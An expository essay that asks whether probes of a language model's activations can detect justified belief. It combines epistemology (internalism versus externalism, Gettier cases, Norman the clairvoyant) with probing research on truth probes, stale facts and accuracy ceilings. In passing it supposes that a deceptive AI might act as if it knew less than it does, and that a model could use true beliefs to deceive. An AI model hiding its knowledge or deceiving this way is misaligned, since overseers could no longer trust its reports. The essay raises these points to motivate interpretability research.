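# Can a language model's internal states show whether its claims are justified?

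## Belief, justification and probes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them using the tokens that came before. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to try to tell whether a statement is true or whether the model takes it to be true.

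Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, distinguishes true beliefs from justified ones. A belief can be true by luck, but it is justified when the believer holds it on good enough grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether those grounds lie wholly inside the believer. This matters because a probe measures only a model's internal states. If justification depends partly on how a thinker is connected to the world, probes may be unable to detect some of it.

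Suppose someone asks a model when the lighthouse on a small island was first lit, and the model correctly answers "1871". It might have learned the date from careful harbour records in its training text. Or the training text might have had nothing on the lighthouse, and the model produced a plausible year that happened to be right. Or a forger might have written everything in the training text about the lighthouse and made up a date that happened to be right.

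The answer and its truth are the same in each case, but the model's internal states probably differ quite a lot between recalling and guessing. A model with no record of the date would tend to spread its probability over many years, while a model trained on fifty mentions of the date would put nearly all of it on one year. But suppose one model learns from genuine records and another from forged records that match them word for word. If training runs identically on both, the two models end up with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and compute the same activations, so nothing inside either model would show which one had learned from the forgery.

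### Truth, belief, justification and knowledge

The claim that the lamp was first lit in 1871 is true if the lamp was first lit that year, whatever anyone believes. A belief is a state of a thinker. In a model, it would be an internal state that represents a claim as true and guides what the model says and does, if models have such states at all. Justification concerns the grounds for a belief. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) sets out the traditional account of knowledge, on which a person knows a claim when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it.

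In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is one there. The animal is a dog, but there is a real sheep in the field that he can't see. John's belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, but he hardly knows that there is a sheep in the field. The model that learned from the forger seems to be in much the same position, because whatever justification it has, it is right by luck.

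Justification comes in two forms. Propositional justification is having good enough grounds to believe a claim, whether or not one believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, whose evidence supports the claim that house prices will rise, though she has not yet thought about it. Doxastic justification is believing a claim because of good grounds. If Alice ignores her evidence and expects higher prices because of a horoscope, she has propositional but not doxastic justification, because her belief is not based on her evidence. Basing is the relation, usually taken to be causal, between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it.

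A model can likewise have evidence for a claim without basing the claim on it. A user might paste the harbour records into the prompt, and the model might answer "1871" only because it tends to give that year for lighthouses. Finding traces of the records in the activations and a state that represents the date as true would not show that the traces produced that state.

### Internalism and externalism

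Philosophers state the dispute about grounds in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when A cannot differ unless B differs. Internalists hold that justification supervenes on what is internal to the thinker, so two thinkers who are identical inside are justified in believing exactly the same things, even if their surroundings differ. Externalists deny this.

Externalism denies only that internal factors alone determine justification, so those factors can still matter. Someone who thinks justification requires both good reasons and a reliable connection to the facts is an externalist. So is a process reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified when the type of process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The dispute is mostly about propositional justification. Doxastic justification also depends on causal links between a thinker's states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy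 notes that many internalists set it aside because those links may count as external. Knowledge is a separate matter, since few philosophers think that two internally identical thinkers must always know the same things.

Internalists disagree about what "internal" means. Mentalists take it to mean the thinker's mental states, while accessibilists take it to mean what the thinker can become aware of by reflection. If a forgotten experience still shapes someone's judgement, it is internal in the mentalist sense because it is part of her mental life, but not in the accessibilist sense because she cannot recall it.

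The acidity of a person's blood is inside her body but external in the epistemologist's sense, because it does not directly determine what her perspective is like and she cannot discover it by introspection. A model's activations are internal in the engineer's sense, but some may likewise be external in the epistemologist's sense. A mentalist would count activations as internal only so far as they make up something like mental states, and an accessibilist would want the model to have some access of its own to them. A probe can therefore pick up facts that no internalist would treat as bearing on justification.

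### How a truth probe is built

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give two reasons not to rely on asking a model what it believes. Models make things up, and a model can answer a question about its beliefs without using any internal record of them, just by producing the sort of reply that its training favours. Probing examines the model's internal states instead of its reply.

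The work starts with a list of statements that researchers have labelled: y = 1 for a true one such as "Paris is the capital of France", y = 0 for a false one such as "Penguins can fly". They run each statement through the model, leaving its weights as they are, and save the activation vector h at one chosen layer. They often take it at the last token, because information flows forward through the text and only the last position can draw on the whole statement. The probe receives h and never the words. A linear truth probe then computes

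p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives p of about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for true statements and low for false ones, usually by minimising a penalty of −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The list w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

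A good fit to the training statements proves very little. The vector h can have thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred statements, some direction will nearly always separate the true ones from the false ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on statements that were not used to train it, preferably on new topics. For example, they might train it on statements about cities and test it on statements about animals.

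Even a probe that passes such a test has learned from labels that record what the researchers take to be true, and nothing in the procedure refers to what the model believes. The statements also have to be settled and uncontroversial, and the truth of such statements correlates with other properties, such as being easy to check online or accepted by most people in the West. The probe might have learned to detect any of these properties instead of truth.

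The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher value in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would classify only three of the five statements correctly. AUROC measures how well the values order the statements, whatever the cut-off, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify individual statements.

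### When an internal state counts as a belief

A direction that separates true from false statements might have no effect on the model's behavior. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If beliefs help explain why models do well at their tasks, many of those beliefs should be true. Coherence requires the representation to follow logic, or the laws of probability if it comes in degrees. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. Early truth probes failed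 the coherence requirement on sentences containing "not".

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is for the interpreter's benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for every topic would in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could decode them in a new area.

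The use condition requires the model to draw on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it works out what to output. Researchers can test this by intervening. Suppose someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. This condition seems the hardest of the four to check in general, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its aims, and a system that aims to deceive can use true beliefs to do so.

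None of the four conditions requires a belief to have grounds, so a state could satisfy all of them and still have come from the forger. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a condition closer to justification, that the model should draw reasonable conclusions from its evidence. They grant that this might be more appealing philosophically, since whoever controls the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs, much as Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him about everything. They chose accuracy because reasonableness is much harder to test for, and because true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones do. They add that reasonableness might be the better test for models trained on specially made data. Their practical choice is fair for finding beliefs, but it means that evidence for a belief-like state is not yet evidence that the belief is justified.

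### Definitions of knowledge for models

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. Under these definitions, a model believes a claim when it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. The last column of the table shows how each definition applies to the forged lighthouse records.

| Account of knowledge | The model knows a claim when | The date learned from the forger |
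|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | the claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it | Known, if the model's other beliefs fit |
| Justified true belief | the claim is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable" | Known, if there is a rationale for it |
| Knowledge as basic | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Known, if stored there |
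| Intellectual virtue | the claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | Unclear |
| Predictive success | the model probably has coherent true belief both in the claim and in the relevant claims it leads to | Known, if the relevant conclusions are true as well |

The coherence requirement is very strict, since no one believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The justification clause is too weak, at least for present purposes. Fierro and colleagues take "partially interpretable" to mean that the model can provide a rationale for the claim, possibly by ad hoc methods. But a rationale made up afterwards need not be what the belief rests on, and the model trained by the forger could fluently cite its forged records. So the definition doesn't require the belief to rest on the rationale, or the rationale to be good. Fierro and colleagues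 concede that it is still an open question which ways of justifying a claim are valid.

### The case against model beliefs

Some philosophers and scientists think it is a mistake to look for a model's beliefs, because models do not believe anything. Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare-bones model does not "really" know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth at least some of the time because that helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

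In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the blunt reading of his earlier argument and explains that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word ordinarily applies to creatures that can check the world for themselves. A person who is asked whether a pot is full can walk over and look, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. As systems gain vision, tools and bodies, applying the word to them requires fewer caveats.

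In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make an argument that the reply about evolution does not answer. They argue that even a model that represents the world accurately may lack beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, and not every representation is. If someone imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, the imagining is not defective just because it is false, but the same belief would be. In a model trained purely to predict text, a false representation that improves the predictions is doing all it is supposed to do, so it is not a belief. Further training that rewards truthfulness, or a camera that ties the model to its surroundings, might make truth the standard. They admit that human raters reward what the raters think is true, which may not be close enough to truth.

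If a state counts as a belief only because of what training selected it for, then, oddly, two models with the same activations could differ in whether they believe anything. A probe reads only activations, so on this view external factors would be a problem for detecting belief as well as justification.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have a definite meaning only through a speaker's intentions, and that models have no such intentions. For example, whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker meant. If they are right, "1871" was not a claim, and there is nothing to justify. Krzanowski and Lipińska also go further, treating belief as a mental state that machines lack by their nature, which more or less rules out machine belief by definition.

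In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk through likely words, and hold that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. The second claim is empirical, and a truth probe that worked on new topics would be evidence against it, though reading a statement and generating one are different tasks.

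In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that people can reasonably attribute beliefs to a model unless there is good reason not to, because belief, unlike conscious experience, is a metaphysically undemanding state. Failure on a particular task is not necessarily such a reason. For example, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, which is closer to bad eyesight than to bad reasoning.

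*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adds behavioural evidence. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. They used one kind of answer to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other kind. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, and much lower for weaker ones, on a measure that extends AUROC to answers of any type. This is strong evidence that the capable models' answers are coherent and predictable, but, as Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept it and still deny that the number is a belief.

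More experiments may not settle whether language models have beliefs, because, as Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, such disputes stem from deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. The question about probes can be answered without resolving this dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" for states that make a system's behaviour interpretable as if it believed something, whether or not it really does. A sceptic can read "belief" as "quasi-belief" throughout.

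"Justified" also needs a definition that doesn't assume models have beliefs. A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading can be correct by accident or because the instrument works and is in the right place. Similarly, we can ask whether the text a model was given supports the claim, whether that text produced the model's internal state, and whether states formed that way are usually accurate. We can also ask whether two models could be identical internally even though only one of them got its date from honest records.

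## What a probe of internal states can detect in principle

Let J be 1 when a claim has a given status, such as being true, justified or known, and 0 when it doesn't. A probe computes its output only from the activations h, so it gives the same output whenever h is the same. If a particular h comes up in ten cases and J = 1 in seven of them, a probe that outputs 1 for this h is right seven times, and one that outputs 0 is right three times. A probe that chooses at random between the two outputs is right at most seven times on average.

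### The ceiling on accuracy

The best possible probe therefore outputs whichever value of J is more common given h. Its accuracy is

A* = average over h of max(P(J = 1 | h), P(J = 0 | h)).

Here P(J = 1 | h) is the share of cases with state h in which the claim has the status, and the average weights each state by how often it occurs. If a model is in state A 60% of the time and state B 40% of the time, and J = 1 in 90% of the A cases and 50% of the B cases, the ceiling is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. More training data or a better probe could raise the accuracy to at most 74%.

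If J supervenes on h, no two cases share a state but differ in J, so for every h one of the two probabilities is 1, and the ceiling is 100%. Internalists should therefore accept that a perfect detector of justification exists, provided that h includes everything they count as internal (the activations at a single layer and position might leave some of it out). That does not mean anyone could build one, since a table listing the value of J for every possible state would be a perfect detector even though nobody could write it.

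The perfect detector may also be nonlinear. Suppose two entries of h record whether each of two sources supports (+1) or contradicts (−1) the date 1871 for the lighthouse, and let J = 1 when the sources agree. No straight line puts (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) on one side and the two mixed cases on the other. A linear probe therefore classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe that multiplies the two entries can classify all four.

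Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat linear probes as the first level of a hierarchy whose second level adds products of pairs of entries. They prove that, under standard conditions, two models that always produce the same output scores have final-layer states that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They also prove that the only simple families of probes preserved under every such change of coordinates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. In one of their tests, on agreement between tokens, probes with products scored 17 to 20 points higher in AUROC than linear ones. So a linear probe's failure to find J is fairly weak evidence that h does not determine J.

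If J does not supervene on h, some states occur both with J = 1 and with J = 0, and the highest accuracy a probe can reach depends on how often each happens. Suppose a hundred copies of the lighthouse model have the same weights and, as some externalists would say, the copies trained on forged records are not justified in believing the date. If one copy was trained on forged records, a probe that always outputs "justified" is right 99% of the time. If fifty were, no probe can beat 50%, even though the models' internal states are the same in both cases. Under externalism, detection is therefore still possible, but its accuracy depends on the environment in which people use the probe. That accuracy can fall sharply without any change in the probe or the model, and someone who watches only the activations would not notice.

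### Answers that go stale

Suppose a model with frozen weights can name the holders of 100 public offices. All 100 answers were right when training ended, but five of the offices have since changed hands. These changes left no trace in the model's states, so given h, each office is equally likely to be one of the five. Let J = 1 when the model's answer is true today. Then P(J = 1 | h) is 0.95 for every question, so the ceiling is 95%.

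A probe reaches this ceiling by always outputting "true". It doesn't separate true answers from false ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it finds none of the five stale answers. Once 50 offices have new holders, the same probe scores 50%. Once 80 do, it scores 20%, although the ceiling is back up to 80% because a probe could always output "false".

If someone looked up the five changes and wrote them into the probe as exceptions, it would score 100%, but the information would have come from the news through the probe's labels, and the list would be out of date after the next resignation. The probabilities in the formula have to cover the cases in which people will use the probe, including later ones. A frozen model computes the same h for the same question in March and in October, even if the right answer has changed in between.

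In practice, the states probably do carry information about whether a question is time-sensitive. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that can change over time with facts that can't, and found differences in six models' confidence and internal representations. Suppose that 10 of the 100 offices have very short terms, that four of the five changes were among these ten, and that a probe can tell short terms from long ones. The probe would have a high AUROC for picking out stale answers, about 0.87, but it couldn't tell which four of the ten short-term answers were stale. Its best accuracy would also still be 95%, because most answers are right even among the ten.

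This matters for a result that seems to contradict the example. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, trained linear probes to detect whether a fact had changed since a model's training, using facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Across six models, the probes had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts they had not been trained on. The study used only questions about years after each model's training, because otherwise a probe can do well just by detecting the year in the prompt. Detectors of uncertainty and of correctness stayed near chance on the same task.

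One reason a model's state could reflect a change that happened after its training is that the model may have learned which facts were likely to change. For example, football clubs replace coaches often, and a model may have learned that a president's last permitted term was about to end. Such traces are information about J, and the formula gives a probe credit for them, but they only indicate which answers are likely to go out of date, not which ones did.

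Elbadry and colleagues reply that the probe depends on the model, not just the question. They took facts that changed after one model's training ended but before another's did, gave both models identical prompts, and applied each model's own probe. The older model got the higher score with a probability of at least 0.975. This shows that the probes respond to more than the wording. However, the newer model had trained on data from after the change, so its states could carry a trace of it. Every fact tested had also changed, so an older model's probe that gave a high score to any question about recent years would have produced the same result. The experiment doesn't show how well a model can separate offices that changed after its training from similar offices that didn't.

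*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a related test. Its probes used the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model, without intervention, would give the current answer or a superseded one. For one model, the probe did better than a classifier that used surface features of the text in medicine (AUROC 0.631 against 0.411, with only 75 questions) but worse in law (0.316 against 0.461, with only 36). The paper concludes that the activations help predict the model's answer, which doesn't establish that the model recognises which answer is current.

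### Truth and knowledge have a ceiling too

The office-holder example shows that the limit applies to truth as well as justification. "She is the prime minister" can be true one week and false the next while a frozen model computes the same h. Knowledge requires truth, so h does not determine whether the model has knowledge either. Even an internalist about justification has to accept that a probe for knowledge is limited by facts outside the model.

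An argument that externalism rules out probes for justification would therefore rule out truth probes too. To object only to justification probes, a critic would have to show that justification correlates less well with h than truth does, but sometimes it correlates better. A process reliabilist might count a belief as justified when the process that produced it is right at least 90% of the time, leaving aside for now the problem of saying which process that is. When five of the 100 offices have changed hands, all 100 answers come from a process that is right 95% of the time, so all 100 are justified, including the five false ones. A probe that always outputs "justified" is then right every time, while no truth probe can be right more than 95% of the time. When 50 offices have changed hands, the process is no longer reliable. If current reliability is what counts, all 100 answers are then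 unjustified, and the same probe is wrong every time.

Some truths, such as the fact that 7,919 is prime, don't depend on the surroundings. If h determines which mathematical statement the model has read, it also determines whether that statement is true, so a probe for mathematical truth could in principle be 100% accurate. But to reach that accuracy, it would have to do the mathematics itself or read the result from a model that had done it.

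*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares an outcome that a model's internal state determines with one that it does not. The study asked small models factual questions, probed their states just before the first word of the answer, and compared each probe with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. The states of two models added 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points of accuracy in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. The states of one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, added about 3 points or less, within the noise, in predicting whether the answer would be correct.

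Kazei explains that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the model's internal state must encode it, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". This fits the formula. The models always output their most likely next token, so their internal states determine whether they refuse, and the ceiling on a probe's accuracy at detecting refusal is 100%.

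But a model's states can track correctness. On two public sets of trivia questions, the states of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the developers of the other models report no such training. If this training caused the gain (the study did not test this directly), then developers can strengthen the correlation between h and J on purpose.

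### Reading more than the activations

A frozen model computes its activations h from the prompt, and computation cannot add information about the world, so in one sense the activations can't reveal anything that the prompt doesn't. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this point about BERT, an earlier language model whose representations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself.

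The activations also preserve all the information in the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. Exceptions require someone to engineer the weights, for instance by giving two words exactly the same starting vector. The researchers found none in billions of comparisons on six models. The prompt and the state therefore determine each other, so the best possible probe of that state could in principle detect exactly what a reader with unlimited time and skill could work out from the prompt.

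Real readers are limited, so a probe can still beat them, as Kazei's result for Llama suggests, but it doesn't always. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used the states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a reply, before the reply had stated any answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. It had an AUROC of 0.758. A language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text did better.

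A detector could also read other inputs along with h. Extra inputs never lower the ceiling, because the detector can ignore any that don't help, but they raise it only when they change the best guess.

| What the detector reads besides h | What it can newly tell apart | What still looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Models with different training, if one detector serves several | A model trained on genuine records and one trained on word-for-word forgeries |
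| The date of use | A time when few answers are likely to be stale and a time when many are | Which of the answers are stale |
| Logs of searches and other tool use | An answer checked today on an official page and an answer given from memory | An honest page and a forged one that leaves the same log |
| The training history | Documents from a known archive and documents from an anonymous upload | Offices that did and did not change hands after training, and forgeries planted in the archive before anyone copied it |

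Weights help least because they are the same for every answer a frozen model gives, so they cannot distinguish one answer from another, although they may make the activations easier to interpret. Tool logs help most with stale answers, because a search brings in information from after training. If the model reads the search result, the activations h will also contain that information, and the log then adds evidence of where the text came from.

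Reliabilists care about how a model came to hold a belief, so its training history matters to them. Many internalists would say that this history is irrelevant to justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes internalism as typically a "time-slice view", on which a thinker's justification at a given moment depends on her internal condition at that moment. On this view, her past matters only through its effects on her present condition.

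Reading more cannot remove the limit entirely. If a record doesn't include the fact itself, there could be two worlds that match in everything on the record but differ in J. But if worlds with a forged archive are very rare, a detector that reads the archive's catalogue will very rarely be wrong because of them.

### Carrying information, making it readable and using it

The usual measure of how much information h carries about J is mutual information, I(J; h) = H(J) − H(J | h), where H(J) is the uncertainty about J in bits and H(J | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to this quantity. With five untraceable changes among the 100 offices, H(J) is about 0.29 bits and h removes none of it, yet the probe still scores 95%. If h reveals which offices have short terms, as in the variant above, it carries about 0.11 bits, but the best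 accuracy is still 95%.

A state can also carry information that no practical probe could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces mutual information with a measure that depends on a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear probes. It measures how much access to the state lowers the best prediction loss any predictor in the family can achieve. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. Encrypting a text lowers its usable information, and decrypting it restores that information (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). Processing can therefore make information more usable without creating any, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, and this is the main advantage of activations over raw text.

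The choice of probe depends on whether the question is what information the internal state h carries or what the model has worked out. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in h. This is right for the first question. But a large enough probe could solve the problem itself, using h only as a copy of the prompt, and its success would then show very little about what the model had worked out.

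Even readable information may not amount to knowledge. Alex Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) opens a series of posts on what it would take, physically, for knowledge to build up in a region of the world. One candidate is an increase in the region's mutual information with its surroundings, but almost everything would then count. Light bouncing off nearby objects strikes a rock and disturbs its electrons, so the rock's microscopic state carries a great deal of information about those objects, yet the rock doesn't know anything about them. Counting only stable, high-level states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory, doesn't solve the problem, because a video camera that never stopped recording would then know far more than a person.

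One reader of the series replied that mutual information is the right definition of knowledge after all, and that the rock does hold this knowledge if one considers it in enough physical detail. Flint answered that he is interested in information that a system is ready to act on. He would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but would worry much less if it had only stored some videos of people.

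Requiring the system to act on the information would be too strict, though. Flint's counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew map a coastline but before anyone uses the map. The crew seem to have gained knowledge and then lost it. Flint also wants a test that examines a machine's internals, because a deceptive AI might act as if it knew less than it does. He rejects every definition of knowledge he considers in his series, but he makes a good case that finding information about J in h is not enough to show that the model knows anything about J.

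In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets out three conditions under which a model's activations represent a property of its inputs, and says how to test each.

- Information: the activations bear information about the property. The test is whether researchers can train a probe that predicts it on new inputs.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task. The test is to alter the activations so that no plausible probe can read the property as clearly, leave everything else as it was, and see whether performance gets worse.
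- Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong. The test is to change them so that they indicate a different value, and see whether the model then treats the input as if it had that value.

For example, suppose a model filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us" correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does so because it represents "man" as singular, removing the information about number should make the two verbs roughly equally likely. The test is hard partly because nobody knows how the model's later layers decode that information. Probes stand in for the decoding process, and Harding considers it an open question which probes are plausible stand-ins.

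Harding also points out that it makes no sense to ask how much information a single activation vector carries on its own. A vector carries information only as one of a set of vectors from a range of inputs, and only relative to some way of decoding them. Because of this dependence on the environment, the same vector can be informative about J in one range of cases and uninformative in another.

The stale-fact probes seem to meet the condition on information, but the evidence that the models use that information is mixed. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction associated with stale answers from Llama-2's activations, none of 300 outputs changed, and in two other models fewer than 10% did. Adding a large amount of that direction made the stale answer less likely, so the models could respond to the signal but mostly did not rely on it. Kazei found that pushing Qwen's state along the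 refusal direction made nearly all of 30 wrong answers open with refusal wording, though only about a third of them went on to refuse. Pushing along the direction that predicted correctness had no comparable effect.

Philosophers disagree about the condition on misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that information in Fred Dretske's sense can never be false, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information is only a correlation and allows for errors. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and can be dropped from the list of conditions. It also argues that a general account should not follow Harding in making representation relative to a task. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider the misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes.

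Harding notes that a system can represent something incorrectly either because the part that produces the representation has malfunctioned, or because the environment has changed while the system worked as usual. The five outdated claims about office-holders are errors of the second kind (some philosophers would not even call them misrepresentations), so a probe has no internal fault to find.

The same goes for justification. Suppose researchers found a state that met all of Harding's conditions for representing a claim as coming from a good source. A probe might then detect perfectly which claims the model represents as well sourced. But the model that learned from the forger would be in the same state when it gave the date 1871, and so would wrongly represent that date as well sourced. Among the claims the probe flags, the share that really are well sourced would depend on how common forgers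 are.

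## The internalist view that justification lies in the thinker's reasons

An internalist would say that the share of forgers in the world doesn't affect whether the model's belief is justified. On this view, a thinker's reasons determine what she is justified in believing, and the forged records gave the model the same reasons for believing 1871 that genuine ones would have. This seems promising for probes, because it places everything that determines justification inside the thinker. The best-known argument for internalism describes someone whose belief is reliably true but who has no reasons for it.

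### Norman the clairvoyant

In an example Laurence BonJour published in 1980, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him a true belief about where the President is, namely New York City. Nothing else he is aware of counts for or against it.

Many people find it absurd to call Norman's belief justified, because from his own point of view it is just a hunch. BonJour thought that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that Norman would have given this one up if he had. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, points out that BonJour requires a thinker to have reason to believe that her belief has a reliable source, while most internalists only require her to be aware of some grounds for it. If Norman's beliefs simply pop into his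 head, he fails the weaker requirement too.

Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments rest on a highly questionable idea of epistemic responsibility. But internalists can drop talk of duty and still say that Norman is unjustified. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has then. For example, nobody has evidence favouring an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so everyone should suspend judgement about it. Norman should also suspend judgement about where the President is, because he has no evidence either way.

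A person can hold an unjustified belief without being to blame for it. A paranoid man who can't help believing that he is being spied on doesn't deserve blame, but his belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it.

An externalist might ask how Norman differs from someone who sees a book and spontaneously believes that there is a book in front of her. Feldman and Conee answer that she has a visual experience, which is evidence, while Norman has nothing comparable. Even if clairvoyance gave him images of the President in New York, he would still lack her other evidence. Her experiences fit together, and since childhood other people have confirmed that what looks like a book usually is one.

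A language model could be in Norman's position. Suppose a model nearly always gives the right year for lighthouses because of some regularity in its weights, but nothing in its prompt or in what it represents supports one year over another. A truth probe might work very well on these answers, but an evidentialist would still say the model had no justification for them.

### Must norms be able to guide?

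Internalists also argue that norms of belief must be able to guide people. If a person should hold only justified beliefs, she must be able to tell when a belief is not justified. Michael Huemer, for instance, holds that if two situations seem the same to someone in every epistemically relevant respect, it can't be true that she should believe a claim in one and suspend judgement in the other. The reliability of a hidden faculty can change without anything seeming different to her, so on this view it can't affect what she should believe.

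But people can't always tell what is going on inside them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the norm that someone who doesn't feel cold should not turn on the heat. If a room warms very slowly, there will probably be a moment when she no longer feels cold but can't be sure of it. The norm still applies to her. If that is right, a norm can apply to people who can't tell whether they are complying with it, and the argument gives no special reason to limit norms of belief to internal conditions. Feldman and Conee don't rely on this argument, and they compare justification to the standard for an A in a course, which many students can't reach.

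### Nour at dinner

Srinivasan replies to the Norman example with a case that has the same structure, but in which the belief seems justified. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a friend from university. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist. She can't recall anything he did that would support this, and would say that she "just knows". In fact he is racist, and she subconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour.

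Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is clearly justified. But like Norman, Nour has a reliable sensitivity that she doesn't know about, and she can't cite any grounds for her belief. Srinivasan concludes that either both beliefs are justified or neither is, unless internalists can find a relevant difference between them. She thinks people's intuitions about the two cases differ because Nour lives under an oppressive system that hides the truth, and in such a setting what matters is whether someone can still detect it.

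Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, suggests that Nour, unlike Norman, has no strong reason to distrust her hunch, because people often form beliefs from cues they can't name. Norman has a reason to distrust his belief because he knows that he learns about distant places through his senses and not by clairvoyance. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence against his power, but Schwarz finds this hard to imagine and says the belief would no longer seem unjustified to him if Norman's evidence really were balanced. Schwarz also changes Nour's story so that the host has Asperger's syndrome and she picks up on that. Her belief still seems justified, though it has nothing to do with oppression.

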